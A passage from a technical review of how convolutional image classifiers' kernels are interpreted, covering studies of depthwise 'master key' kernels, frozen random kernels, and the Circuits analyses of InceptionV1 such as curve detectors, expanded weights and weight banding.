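ConvNeXtV2 Huge is 3.3 points more accurate than Tiny with the same training images, yet its share of labelled kernels is 15 points lower. Across all ten networks, the correlation between accuracy and the share is 0.50, but without ConvMixer it drops to 0.07. The claim therefore rests almost entirely on one network with noisy kernels. (The retina comparison gives ConvNeXtV2 Large an accuracy of 85.8% instead of 84.3%, which hardly changes the correlations.)

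The full list of networks that Babaiee and colleagues provide makes the claim look worse. Within each of these families, the share falls as the networks grow:

| Family | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | Tiny, 95.21% | XLarge, 87.67% |
| HorNet | Tiny, 80.71% | Large, 68.58% |
| MogaNet | Tiny, 80.82% | XLarge, 55.30% |

Large networks may have more kernels than they need, and training may leave some of the extra ones noisy. If so, a low share would be a sign of spare capacity, like the degenerate layers that Gavrikov and Keuper found in oversized networks. Among networks with 5×5 kernels, the share ranged from about 50% in some EfficientNets to 87% in a MobileNetV3.

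Babaiee and colleagues also report that more training data made kernels easier to classify. This holds for ConvNeXtV2, particularly the Huge model, but in the original ConvNeXt Tiny the share of kernels that could be classified fell from 95.21% to 88.09% with the larger training set.

They tested the link to generalisation more directly by training a ConvMixer on only ten ImageNet classes for 200 passes, without any regularisation, so that it would memorise its training images. Its kernels had no clear patterns, and neither did those of the same network trained on CIFAR-10. Varied training images may well be necessary for clean shapes. But regularisation usually includes a penalty on large weights, which shrinks whatever the training doesn't use. Without this penalty, the random starting weights can remain visible in the kernels, whether or not the network has memorised anything.

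### Why ordinary kernels looked unstructured

In both studies, randomly chosen kernels from ordinary convolutions looked like noise compared with the depthwise ones. Kernel size explains part of the difference, since VGG, ResNet and DenseNet mostly use 3×3 kernels, which leave little room for a recognisable shape. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the 3×3 depthwise kernels in MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet still formed centre-surround groups.

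The main reason is probably that an ordinary layer filters space and mixes channels in the same weights. Suppose that a layer does the same job as a pointwise layer with weights Q, a depthwise layer with clean shapes d, and another pointwise layer with weights P, with no activation functions between them. The kernel from input channel i to output channel j is then

$$K_{ji}=\sum_m P_{jm}\,Q_{mi}\,d_m$$

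Each kernel is a mixture of all the clean shapes. For example, mixing the blur (1, 2, 1) and the edge detector (−1, 0, 1) with weights of 2 and 1 gives the kernel (1, 4, 3). After centring, its cosine is 0.76 with the blur and 0.65 with the edge detector, so it isn't a clean example of either. Other weights give other intermediate shapes. If the weights vary enough, the kernels spread all the way round a circle, and clustering would find no distinct groups even though the whole layer uses just two shapes.

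Ordinary kernels are far from random. Gavrikov and Keuper found in their survey that they vary mainly along about five components instead of nine. Zhang and colleagues also found that, in layers that reduce resolution, an ordinary filter often has one or a few prominent kernels that look like blurs, while the rest are faint. A random sample of individual kernels will contain mostly faint ones, and scaling each to the same range makes them look as important as the prominent ones.

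## Replacing learned kernels with a few fixed ones

Clustering groups kernels that look alike, but these kernels may still function differently in the network. A more direct test is to replace every kernel in a group with one representative and measure how much the network's accuracy drops. If the kernels in each group function similarly, the drop should be small.

Researchers run this test in two ways. In a swap, they replace the kernels of a trained network with the representatives and leave its other weights unchanged, which shows how well the representatives describe that network. In frozen training, they fix the representatives before training and train only the other weights. A good result from frozen training shows that a network can work with these kernels, though it might work just as well with quite different ones.

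The substitution also saves memory, and in 2018 Son and colleagues used k-means to compress ordinary kernels. At 32 bits per weight, the layer from the first section, with 8,192 kernels of size 3×3, needs about 2.36 million bits. If k-means sorts the kernels into 256 groups, the software only has to store the 256 average kernels and an 8-bit group number for each original kernel, which takes about 139,000 bits, or 17 times less.

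Successful compression doesn't show that kernels form natural groups, though. With 256 averages available, most kernels will be fairly close to one of them even if the kernels are spread evenly. A test with only four or eight replacement kernels is much stricter.

### Standard edge and blur kernels

Zhang and colleagues noticed blurs and edge detectors among the depthwise kernels of mobile networks. They then built a small network, VGNet, that uses textbook versions of these kernels, six edge detectors and two Gaussian blurs. In most blocks, half of the channels skip the depthwise layer, because so many trained kernels had resembled the identity kernel. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet.

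| Layers that halve the resolution | Other depthwise layers | Last depthwise layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Learned | Learned | 67.6% |
| Blurs | Learned | Learned | 68.0% |
| Blurs | 6 edge detectors, 2 blurs | Learned | 66.8% |
| Blurs | 6 edge detectors, 2 blurs | 6 edge detectors, 2 blurs | 66.2% |
| Blurs | 4 edge detectors | Learned | 66.1% |
| Blurs | 4 edge detectors | 4 edge detectors | 64.4% |

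Fixing the last layer lowers accuracy by 0.6 points when the fixed set includes blurs and by 1.7 points when it has only edge detectors. Zhang and colleagues had seen mostly blurs in the last layers of trained networks, so in this case looking at the kernels correctly predicted which replacements would work. But none of these versions used fixed random kernels, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy depends on the chosen shapes.

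### Moving frozen kernels between networks

Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2024), in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, proposed the much broader idea that there are general-purpose "master key" sets of kernels for visual data, and that depthwise kernels tend to converge to them whatever the dataset, task or architecture.

To test this, they copied the depthwise kernels of a trained network into a new one, froze them, and trained all the other weights on different images. They first used a split of ImageNet into man-made and natural objects. Yosinski and colleagues had used the same split in 2014 with an ordinary convolutional network and found that accuracy fell as they copied deeper layers. Many researchers took this as evidence that deep layers specialise.

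ConvNeXt Tiny showed no such fall. It reached 86.9% on the natural objects both with its own kernels and with all the kernels from the man-made objects. Shuffling the copied kernels across layers gave 86.2%. Repeating only the kernels from the first three layers through the rest of the network gave 86.9% again.

However, Yosinski and colleagues froze ordinary filters, which also mix channels. Babaiee and colleagues froze only the spatial kernels and let the network relearn the channel mixing from scratch. Their result is therefore compatible with specialised deep layers, as long as the specialisation lies in the mixing.

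They then moved kernels between seven datasets, using a small network called ConvNeXt Femto. These are the accuracies on two of the target datasets, one of food and one of cat and dog breeds:

| Source of the frozen kernels | Training images in the source | Accuracy on Food-101 | Accuracy on Oxford Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.2 million | 87.6% | 56.0% |
| Food-101 | 75,000 | 87.3% | 61.9% |
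| Sketch | 50,000 | 86.1% | 63.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 83.6% | 56.8% |
| STL-10 | 5,000 | 81.8% | 60.0% |
| Oxford Pets | 4,000 | 78.2% | 52.4% |
| Oxford Flowers | 2,000 | 79.1% | 45.2% |
| None (kernels trained as usual) | – | 87.6% | 36.3% |

Babaiee and colleagues conclude that kernels from larger datasets consistently work better. This roughly fits the Food-101 column, where using kernels from Pets lowered the score by about nine points. Kernels learned from few images are evidently not general. But the conclusion doesn't fit the Pets column, where kernels from 50,000 sketches did better than kernels from ImageNet, which has far more images and includes many dogs.

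The last two rows are the most puzzling because, on Pets, even kernels from 2,000 flower photographs beat kernels trained on Pets itself. Freezing itself seems to help when images are scarce, perhaps because it leaves the network fewer trainable weights for memorising them. The study did not include a run with frozen random kernels, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from freezing.

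Babaiee and colleagues also transferred kernels between architectures. They put all the kernels of a larger network in a list and filled the channels of ConvNeXt Femto from the start of the list, so a kernel could end up at a different depth. On Pets, kernels from ConvNeXt Tiny trained on ImageNet gave 67.0% accuracy, and those from three HorNets gave between 58.8% and 63.3%. As with the shuffled kernels, a kernel's exact position mattered little once the other weights had been trained with it in place.

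### The search for eight kernels

*The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, a 2025 paper by the same team, narrows the hypothesis to a single set of eight kernels. To get candidates, the team trained the previous section's one-number autoencoder again, on 7×7 kernels, and decoded 50 evenly spaced codes.

For each learned kernel f, the team looked for the closest match of the form

$$f\approx a\,t+b$$

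where t is a candidate, a is a scale, and b is a constant added to all 49 weights. Because t has a mean of zero and a length of one, the best values are simply a = t·f and b = the mean of f. The method picks the candidate with the smallest remaining error, which is the one whose cosine with the centred kernel is largest in magnitude.

The offset b restores the mean that centring removed. The three-weight template (−0.41, 0.82, −0.41) from the previous section reproduces the blur (1, 2, 1) with a = 0.82 and b = 1.33, and the sharpening kernel (−1, 2, −1) with a = 2.45 and b = 0. A negative a turns a bright centre into a dark one. "Eight kernels" therefore means eight families of kernels, and kernels in the same family can have very different effects.

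To reduce the 50 candidate kernels, the team removed them one at a time from ConvNeXtV2 Tiny, always choosing the one whose removal lowered ImageNet accuracy the least. Accuracy held fairly steady until about ten were left. The team then took the best ten, added four similar candidates for each, and repeated the search, which ended with eight. A search on the smaller ConvNeXtV2 Pico produced a similar set.

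Swapping the results into trained networks, with no further training, gave these ImageNet accuracies:

| Network | Learned kernels | Original | 50 candidates | 10 evenly spaced candidates | 8 from the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2 Pico | 2,944 | 80.3% | 75.0% | 23.4% | 73.1% |
| ConvNeXtV2 Tiny | 6,624 | 83.0% | 75.4% | 1.0% | 76.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2 Base | 18,048 | 84.9% | 80.5% | 1.4% | 79.3% |
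| ConvNeXtV2 Large | 27,072 | 85.8% | 83.2% | 3.0% | 81.2% |
| ConvNeXtV2 Huge | 49,632 | 86.3% | 84.0% | 2.0% | 82.8% |
| HorNet Tiny | 11,488 | 82.3% | 79.4% | 66.3% | 76.0% |
| HorNet Small | 17,232 | 83.5% | 81.3% | 70.5% | 78.1% |

The swap keeps an impressive amount of accuracy, given that it replaces the about 2.4 million depthwise weights in ConvNeXtV2 Huge with 392 template weights plus, for each kernel, a choice of template and its own values of a and b. The eight templates also carry over to HorNet, a different architecture that was not used in the search.

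The search used ImageNet accuracy, however, so the result is not based purely on weights. The selection seems to have favored the network used for the search, ConvNeXtV2 Tiny, which is the only one in the table that does better with the eight kernels than with the 50. The others do worse by 1.2 to 3.4 points.

Larger ConvNeXtV2 networks lost less (3.5 points for Huge, 6.3 for Tiny), even though a smaller share of Huge's kernels fitted any label (82% against 97%, as reported in the previous section). Perhaps many of the kernels in Huge that fit no label contribute little, so replacing them badly does no harm. The share of kernels that fit a label therefore doesn't predict how much a network loses when its kernels are replaced.

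As a control, the team also swapped in eight random kernels. The ConvNeXtV2 networks' accuracy fell to about 0.1%, which is chance with 1,000 classes. Random kernels are a very weak baseline, although the paper treats this result as strong evidence for its own eight kernels. The best of eight random 7×7 templates typically has a cosine of about 0.25 with a given learned kernel, so it captures only about 6% of that kernel's squared length after centring. Almost any set of smooth, centred shapes would fit better.

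The ten evenly spaced candidates are more informative. They come from the same autoencoder as the 50, yet four of the five ConvNeXtV2 networks scored 3% or less with them. A trained network can evidently collapse when the set lacks one important shape, however clean the others are. The swap therefore shows that the eight cover the main shapes in these networks, though another set of eight might also work.

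### Training around the eight kernels

The team next trained networks with the eight kernels frozen from the start. They dropped the scale a, arguing that the following pointwise layer can supply it, and kept b as a trainable number for each kernel. (In ConvNeXt a normalisation step sits between the two layers and depends on all the channels together, so the pointwise layer can't supply the scale exactly.) If b is the offset from the fit, a channel's output is

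$$\sum_u \big(t(u)+b\big)\,x(p+u)=\sum_u t(u)\,x(p+u)+b\sum_u x(p+u)$$

Each channel then still learns how much of the patch's total to add to the template's response.

ImageNet accuracy was close to normal:

| Network | Eight frozen kernels | Usual training | Usual training after pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2 Pico | 80.2% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| ConvNeXtV2 Tiny | 82.7% | 82.5% | 82.9% |
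| ConvNeXtV2 Base | 84.6% | 84.3% | 84.9% |
| ConvNeXtV2 Large | 85.4% | 84.5% | 85.8% |
| HorNet Tiny | 81.8% | 82.3% | – |

In the pretraining stage, a network learns to fill in hidden parts of images before it sees any labels. The paper describes the runs with frozen kernels as training from scratch, which would make the middle column the right comparison. But a follow-up by Lindeberg and colleagues, including two members of the original team, started its frozen networks from pretrained weights and reports nearly the same figure for Tiny, 82.70%. If the original runs also started from pretrained weights, the last column is the fair comparison, and the frozen kernels do slightly worse, by 0.1 to 0.4 points, instead of slightly better.

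The gains look large on small datasets. ConvNeXt Femto reached 66.4% on Pets with the eight kernels, compared with 36.3% after ordinary training and 56.0% with frozen kernels from its ImageNet-trained version. On Flowers, the corresponding figures were 77.7%, 66.0% and 73.2%. The advantage disappeared on datasets with more images. On STL-10, the eight kernels roughly tied with the ImageNet kernels (83.1% against 83.2%), and on CIFAR-10 they were slightly worse than ordinary training (96.3% against 96.9%).

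The earlier transfer experiments make the result on Pets less striking. The same network had already reached 52.4% with kernels it had learned on Pets and then kept frozen, so about half of the 30-point gain appears without the eight fixed kernels. Kernels from ConvNeXt Tiny trained on ImageNet gave 67.0%, slightly more than the eight. Freezing decent kernels clearly helps on this dataset, but the eight have no special advantage over kernels from other good sources.

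### Idealised kernels from scale-space theory

If the eight kernels are basic visual operations, a theory of vision might predict them. Lindeberg and colleagues turned to scale-space theory, which describes an image as a family of increasingly blurred copies. The theory starts from requirements on the blurring, such as that it should treat all positions and directions alike and should not create detail that was absent from a less blurred copy. These requirements lead to the Gaussian as the blurring kernel and to its derivatives for detecting edges and lines.

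Images consist of separate pixels, so Lindeberg and colleagues used a version of the Gaussian designed for grids:

$$T(n)=e^{-\sigma^2} I_n(\sigma^2)$$

Here n is the distance from the centre in pixels, σ is the width, and I is the modified Bessel function. With σ = 0.6, close to the value they found for the blur kernel among the eight, the weights along one direction are about 0.01, 0.13, 0.72, 0.13 and 0.01. This kernel blurs its input only slightly.

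They modelled the eight kernels by applying simple operations to this blur:

- Kernels 1 to 4 subtract neighbouring values, as in (−1, 1), with one kernel for each of the four directions.
- Kernels 5 and 6 compare the values on either side of the centre, as in (−½, 0, ½), horizontally and vertically, with a wider blur.
- Kernel 7 sharpens by subtracting a blurred Laplacian from the identity kernel.
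- Kernel 8 is the blur itself.

Matching all 6,624 kernels of ConvNeXtV2 Tiny to these models assigned 4,176 to the blur and 915 to the sharpening kernel. More than three-quarters of the kernels are therefore compact bumps, but they don't all blur, because their offsets and signs vary.

Combining two of these operations can produce another. A horizontal and a vertical edge response, weighted by the cosine and sine of an angle, add up to the response for an edge at that angle. The difference between two opposite one-sided kernels, (0, −1, 1) − (−1, 1, 0) = (1, −2, 1), measures curvature. Lindeberg and colleagues point out that a depthwise network can't combine kernels this directly, since each one acts on a different channel. Combining them works only to the extent that several channels carry similar content.

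The models don't fit all eight kernels equally well. A one-sided difference has a positive and a negative weight of equal size, but kernel 1 has a weight of 0.94 just below the centre and only −0.23 at the centre. After centring, its cosine is 0.95 with a plain copy shifted by one pixel and 0.83 with the pure difference, so calling it a derivative is hard to justify.

Replacing learned kernels with idealised ones lowers accuracy. Lindeberg and colleagues tried six ways of choosing the widths of the idealised kernels. The best one, which matched how far the weights spread from the centre, gave 65.7% accuracy in ConvNeXtV2 Tiny, compared with 76.7% for the eight learned kernels and 83.0% for the original kernels. The two methods that minimised the squared difference from the learned weights gave only 62.3% and 63.8%. Closeness in weights is evidently only a rough guide to accuracy after a swap.

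Training with the kernels frozen almost erased these differences. Averaged over three runs, the idealised kernels reached 82.55%, the learned eight 82.70%, and an ordinary network 82.79%. Making the widths trainable gave 82.61%, although many widths changed considerably, especially for the blurs. These networks also benefited from earlier training, since their other weights were pretrained and a fully trained network determined which of the eight kernels each channel received.

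The 11-point gap in the swap shrank to 0.15 points once the other weights could adapt. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to build networks from simple kernels, but it is a weak test of the theory. It hardly distinguishes good approximations from rough ones, so it can't confirm the exact shapes.

### Frozen random kernels

The obvious control is to freeze kernels with no designed shape. In *The Power of Linear Combinations*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2023) left the spatial kernels at their random starting values and trained everything else. ResNet-18 lost 35.34 points on ImageNet, but the other networks, including ResNet-50 and two MobileNets, lost only 3.21 to 8.19 points.

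The networks that coped well have pointwise layers after their spatial layers. In an ordinary spatial layer with kernels K, followed directly by a pointwise layer with weights P, output j is

$$\sum_m P_{jm}\sum_i K_{mi}*x_i=\sum_i\Big(\sum_m P_{jm}K_{mi}\Big)*x_i$$

The pointwise weights mix the random kernels into new ones, and with enough random kernels they can produce any kernel. ResNet-18's blocks have no pointwise layer after the 3×3 kernels. In real networks that do, normalisation and activation functions usually come between the two layers, so the equation holds only approximately.

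To study the mixing cleanly, Gavrikov and Keuper added a pointwise layer directly after every spatial layer in ResNet-18d, a variant of ResNet-18, and increased the number of random filters. Each setting had one run on ImageNet:

| Spatial filters per output channel | Frozen random kernels | Trained kernels |
|---|---|---|
| No added pointwise layer | 37.85% | 72.60% |
| 1 | 61.28% | 71.82% |
| 8 | 71.30% | 71.88% |
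| 64 | 72.46% | 71.94% |

The gap closes because a 3×3 filter on C channels has 9C weights, so 9C random filters can almost certainly be combined to produce any such filter. In a layer with as many outputs as inputs, that is nine random filters per output channel, and the gap is already down to 0.6 points with eight. By then the combined kernels are effectively learned, since training sets the pointwise weights that combine the random filters.

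A depthwise layer has less of this freedom because the next layer can mix its kernels only to the extent that several channels carry similar content. MobileNets use pointwise layers to expand the number of channels before the depthwise step, which may be why they also did well with frozen random kernels.

ConvNeXt's 7×7 kernels would be harder to replace with random ones. In tests on CIFAR-10, the accuracy gap between frozen and trained kernels grew with kernel size and took more mixing to close. Gavrikov and Keuper found that large trained kernels vary mostly near the centre, while mixtures of ordinary random kernels vary equally everywhere. So eight well-chosen kernels probably outperform ordinary random ones in ConvNeXt. Smooth random kernels concentrated near the centre are a stronger alternative. Trockman and colleagues drew such kernels from their covariance formula, and networks that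 kept them frozen sometimes outperformed networks that trained their kernels from the usual starting weights.

None of the studies of master key kernels includes this control. The 2025 paper uses its eight random kernels only in the swap, where the other weights were not retrained. The frozen-training results therefore support the claim that a depthwise network needs very little variety in its spatial kernels, but they don't show that training converges to these particular eight or that the eight are universal.

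### What is left for the pointwise weights

A network with the eight kernels frozen still distinguishes 1,000 classes, so most of the information it uses to tell one dog breed from another has to be in its other weights. With ConvNeXt's usual fourfold expansion, the pointwise layers in the Tiny network's blocks have about 26 million weights, compared with 325,000 in the depthwise kernels. A few spatial weights also remain trainable in the layer that first cuts the image into patches and in the layers that reduce the resolution.

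Babaiee and colleagues tested the pointwise weights by freezing them and retraining the rest of the network. On Food-101, accuracy dropped from 87.6% to 63.6%, even though the frozen weights came from a network trained on Food-101 itself. The network probably failed to find suitable kernels again, since the old kernels would still have worked with the old pointwise weights. The drop doesn't prove that pointwise weights are specialised, because specialisation to other images can't explain a loss on the same dataset. Babaiee and colleagues also see the drop as a training problem and don't claim that it proves specialisation.

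Some of the learned channel mixing can also be reused. A ResNet-50 kept 92.5% of its usual accuracy on natural objects when all 49 of its convolutional layers, including the 1×1 layers, were copied from a ResNet-50 trained on man-made objects and frozen. The final classifier could apparently build most of the natural classes out of channels learned from man-made objects. Smaller ResNets kept much less of their accuracy.

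A catalogue of kernel shapes is of limited use for reading a depthwise network, because networks for food and for pets can use the same kernels. Whether a channel responds to fur or to melted cheese depends mostly on the weights that connect it to other channels.

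## Reading the weights that connect deeper features

A kernel deep in a network links two learned channels, and its weights are hard to interpret until someone has worked out what both channels respond to. In 2020 and 2021, a team at OpenAI tried to do this for InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier that Google researchers had introduced in 2014. In their articles, known as the Circuits thread, they call a channel a "neuron" and a set of features and the weights connecting them a "circuit".

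### Naming both ends of a kernel

The team identified what most channels detect by running the network. In feature visualisation, a program changes the pixels of an image step by step until the channel responds as strongly as possible. The team also collected the ImageNet photographs that activated a channel most, and fed in artificial images that varied in a single property, such as angle. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares the results to the variable names a programmer invents when reconstructing a program from its machine code.

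The next step is to pick an output channel, find the input channels with the largest weights to it, and print each kernel beside pictures of the two channels it connects. For example, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a channel in a middle layer that responds to cars. Its weights are positive for wheels in the lower part of the patch and for windows in the upper part. The channel therefore depends on the arrangement of the parts as well as their presence, and a list of its strongest inputs would not show that arrangement.

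Voss and colleagues also look at all the input channels at one position, instead of one input channel at all positions. The weights at that position define a combination of channels, which feature visualisation can picture just as it does a single channel. For a car channel, repeating this at each position gives a grid of pictures with windows above wheels. The method works badly if one position responds to several unrelated things, because a single picture has to represent them all.

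Looking only at the largest weights leaves out many small ones, and Voss and colleagues say they don't know how much these matter. Together, they could matter a lot. If every input channel has an activation of 1, five weights of 1 add 5 to the response, while 200 weights of 0.05 add 10. Which weights rank as largest also depends on the scale of each input channel, which is arbitrary in a ReLU network.

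### How curve detectors are wired

The team's most detailed case concerns channels that respond to curves. *Curve Detectors* (2020) explains that the team chose them because curves are only a modest step beyond the Gabor-like edges of the first layer and because artificial curves are easy to generate. An early layer of InceptionV1 has ten such channels, which respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to a different orientation, and together they cover the full circle. When the team rotated an image of a curve, one channel's response faded and the next one's grew. Straight lines and sharp corners did not activate the channels strongly.

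The main inputs to these channels are line detectors and simpler, "early" curve detectors from the layer before. A channel can detect a curve by giving each line detector positive weights where the line it detects is tangent to the curve. For example, the top half of a circle rises on the left, is level at the top and falls on the right. A channel can detect this arc with positive weights for rising lines on the left, level lines at the top and falling lines on the right.

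The 5×5 kernels that connect early curve detectors to full ones follow the same rule. When the early and full detectors prefer the same orientation, the positive weights form an arc, with small negative weights or zeros around it. When they prefer opposite orientations, the weights along the arc are negative. When the orientations differ slightly, the positive weights are often largest on the side of the arc where the two curves match best. The arrangement rotates with the full detector's preferred orientation.

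This rotation is strong evidence for the reading, because someone who has read one kernel can predict the layout of the others. The match between the weights and the channels' names is weaker evidence, because feature visualisation runs on the same weights. If a channel responds to curves while its inputs respond to lines, some arrangement of weights has to produce that result. The kernels show which arrangement the network uses.

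#### A version written by hand

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues tested their understanding by building curve detectors from scratch (*Curve Circuits*, 2021). Their short program set about 50,000 weights, for hundreds of channels in five layers, without copying the learned weights. Gabor filters feed simple line detectors, which feed better line detectors and early curve detectors, and these feed the final curve detectors. The program could be short because the channels of each type are rotated copies of each other.

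The artificial channels responded to synthetic curves in roughly the same way as the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations, but they were less robust to changes in colour and texture. The tangent rule is therefore enough to detect curves, but the learned channels evidently do more than follow it. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they don't understand the role of many of the smaller weights. A match on synthetic curves is also a weaker result than keeping the network's accuracy after swapping the artificial channels for the learned ones, because the later layers normally work with photographs.

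#### Other circuits and other networks

Higher layers contain circuits for objects. Olah and colleagues describe two mirrored sets of channels, one for dog heads that face left and one for heads that face right. Over three layers, each set lowers the other's responses, and the next layer combines them into channels that respond to both directions. A channel for a head with a neck has positive weights for heads only on the side where the head belongs. When the team removed the channel for right-facing heads with necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right. Because the interpretation predicted this error, the result supports it better than the appearance of the kernels does.

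Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, but they call their evidence for shared circuits anecdotal. Similar channels in two networks could still be wired differently. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traced a curve feature in a vision transformer back to line features, and a more complex curve feature back to a mixture of curves and lines. InceptionV1 builds its curve features in the same order, but a transformer has no 5×5 kernels between these features that could be inspected for an arc.

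### Expanded weights

Often there is no single kernel between the two channels of interest. Many parts of InceptionV1 first use a pointwise layer to squeeze the input into fewer channels, which makes the larger convolution that follows cheaper. These squeezed channels tend to be polysemantic, so Voss and colleagues skip them by multiplying the weights on either side:

$$E_{ji}(u)=\sum_m K_{jm}(u)\,Q_{mi}$$

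Here Q is the pointwise weight from input channel i to squeezed channel m, K is the kernel from m to output channel j, and E is called the expanded weight. The arcs in the curve kernels are expanded weights. The formula leaves out the ReLU between the two layers.

When two spatial layers are combined, a weight at offset u in the first kernel and a weight at offset v in the second add their product to the expanded kernel at offset u + v, so two 3×3 layers give a 5×5 expanded kernel. To avoid writing out these sums, the team replaced every nonlinear step in the network with a linear one, or skipped it, and computed the gradient of the output with respect to the earlier channel. In a linear network, this gradient equals the expanded weight.

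Expanding the weights can reveal that a confusing set of inputs has a simple combined effect. One channel in InceptionV1 responds to patches with a black-and-white centre. Its five strongest inputs all contrast black and white with colour. Expanding the weights one layer further back shows that, through all of these inputs, colour in the centre lowers the response.

Expanded weights can also mislead when the ReLU matters. Suppose that channel H is active wherever the image has fine detail. In the next layer, channel A has the weights (1, 0, −1) on H, so it responds to detail on the left but not on the right. Channel B has the weights (−1, 0, 1) and responds to the opposite case. A boundary detector then adds A and B. Its expanded weights on H are

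$$(1,0,-1)+(-1,0,1)=(0,0,0)$$

which suggests that fine detail has no effect on the boundary detector. But if H has the activations (1, 0, 0), A gives 1 and ReLU turns B's −1 into 0, so the boundary detector gives 1. It also gives 1 for (0, 0, 1), and 0 for (1, 1, 1). It responds to any difference between left and right, whichever side has the detail.

Voss and colleagues found this cancellation in a real boundary detector in InceptionV1. They suggest keeping the ReLUs and computing the gradient for a particular image. In the example, the gradient is (1, 0, −1) for the first input and (−1, 0, 1) for the second, so both cases become visible. One can also search for the largest gradient that any input produces, or sort the gradients from many images into typical cases. All these remedies depend on the inputs, so they lose some of the independence from data that makes weights attractive.

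Across several layers, expanded weights often form smooth shapes that remind Voss and colleagues of electron orbitals. They don't know how to interpret these shapes, and the method may produce some of the smoothness itself. If the linear replacement for max-pooling is averaging, it spreads each weight evenly over neighbouring positions. Running the same calculation on an untrained network would show how much of the smoothness comes from training.

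### Non-negative matrix factorisation

A filter with hundreds of kernels is too much to look at one kernel at a time. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) sorts the input channels into a few groups that the filter uses in the same way. First, one arranges the weights in a table V, with a row for each position in the filter and a column for each input channel. NMF then looks for two smaller tables, S and F, whose product comes as close as possible to V:

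$$V_{rc}\approx\sum_{m=1}^{M}S_{rm}\,F_{mc},\qquad S_{rm}\ge 0,\quad F_{mc}\ge 0$$

Each of the M factors combines a group of input channels, listed in F, with a map of where the filter uses that group, listed in S. "As close as possible" usually means the smallest sum of squared differences.

For example, a filter might have three positions and four input channels, with channels 1 and 2 responding to fine detail and channels 3 and 4 to smooth areas.

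| Position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Right | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

Two factors reproduce this table exactly. The first has channel weights (2, 1, 0, 0) and map (2, 1, 0), and the second has channel weights (0, 0, 1, 3) and map (0, 1, 2). In the middle row, for instance, 1 × (2, 1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0, 0, 1, 3) = (2, 1, 1, 3). The filter therefore responds to fine detail on the left and smoothness on the right. Because no entry is negative, the factors cannot cancel each other, which makes each one easier to interpret alone. Singular value decomposition, a related method, allows cancellation.

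Weights can be negative, which standard NMF can't handle, so Voss and colleagues use a "one-sided" version. This usually means that only one of the two tables has to be non-negative, so the other can contain negative values. To display a filter, they reduce its input channels to three factors and use the three maps as the red, green and blue values of a small picture. The result looks much like a picture of a first-layer filter, but the colours represent groups of channels.

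The example resembles a real family of fifteen channels that *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports in an early layer of InceptionV1. These channels respond to fine detail on one side and smoothness on the other. According to Olah and colleagues, they probably help to find the edges of objects in front of a blurred background. For six of these channels, Voss and colleagues could largely explain the weights with two factors, one for fine detail and one for smooth areas, arranged in different directions. The five main channels in the fine-detail factor have weights between 0.55 and 0.93, and those in the other factor have weights between 0.34 and 0.44. This difference doesn't show that the network relies more on fine detail, because doubling a factor's channel weights and halving its map leaves the product unchanged.

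NMF can group channels that should be kept separate. In a boundary detector, for example, it puts the channels for detail on the left and detail on the right into the same factor, because the detector uses both in the same places. Factors also make it harder to trace a circuit through several layers, because ReLU acts on each channel separately. To go back another layer, a researcher has to return to the individual channels. And if every filter has its own factors, researchers have no shared set of terms for describing the whole network.

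### Weight banding

NMF also reveals patterns in channels that nobody has named. When the team displayed the filters of a late layer of InceptionV1 this way, they saw horizontal stripes everywhere, because the weights vary from top to bottom but hardly at all from left to right. The stripes were so uniform, and so unlike the patterns in other layers, that the team first took them for a bug. *Weight Banding* (Petrov, Voss and colleagues, 2021) reports the same stripes in the last convolutional layers of ResNet-50 and VGG19, but not in AlexNet.

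Petrov and colleagues suspected that the cause was global average pooling. This step averages each channel over all positions just before the final classifier, so the classifier receives no information about where something was. They proposed that banded filters preserve some of this information before the pooling.

For example, suppose one column of an image has four positions, with activations from top to bottom of (1, 1, 0, 0) in a sky channel and (0, 0, 1, 1) in a grass channel. Turning the image upside down swaps the two lists, but the average of each channel is still 0.5. Now suppose a filter has a weight of 1 for sky in its upper row, a weight of 1 for grass in its lower row, and a bias of −1. After a ReLU, its output is 1 where sky lies directly above grass and 0 everywhere else. The average output is above 0 for the upright image and 0 for the inverted one, so the two can still be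 told apart after pooling.

To test the idea, they trained a simplified network with six groups of convolutional layers and changed one thing at a time:

| Change | Bands in the last convolutional layer |
|---|---|
| None | Horizontal |
| Images rotated by 90 degrees | Vertical |
| No global average pooling | None |
| Averaging within each row only | None, but clear bands one layer earlier |

The rotated images rule out a numerical fault and show that the direction of the bands comes from the photographs, where up and down differ more consistently than left and right. The bands disappeared when global average pooling was removed, which supports the pooling explanation. However, this change also gave the fully connected layer 49 times as many weights, because it now received all 7×7 positions, and the network overfitted. Averaging within rows is a fairer test because it preserves vertical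 position with only seven times as many weights. It removed the bands from the last layer, as expected, but Petrov and colleagues were surprised to find them in the layer before.

They then retrained InceptionV1, ResNet-50 and VGG19 with the first two changes. Rotation turned the bands in all three networks. Removing the pooling step eliminated the bands in InceptionV1 and ResNet-50 but not in VGG19. The explanation also fits VGG19 poorly because its standard design passes a 7×7 grid to the fully connected layers, which already gives them information about vertical position. Global average pooling is probably a cause of banding, but it can't be the only one.

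### Polysemantic channels and superposition

Reading a connection depends on accurately naming the channels at both ends, and many channels have no single accurate name. One channel in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues checked with feature visualisation that it wasn't responding to a property that cats and cars share. They explain that such channels are a serious problem for reading weights because, if one channel with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single kernel between them stands for up to 25 different connections.

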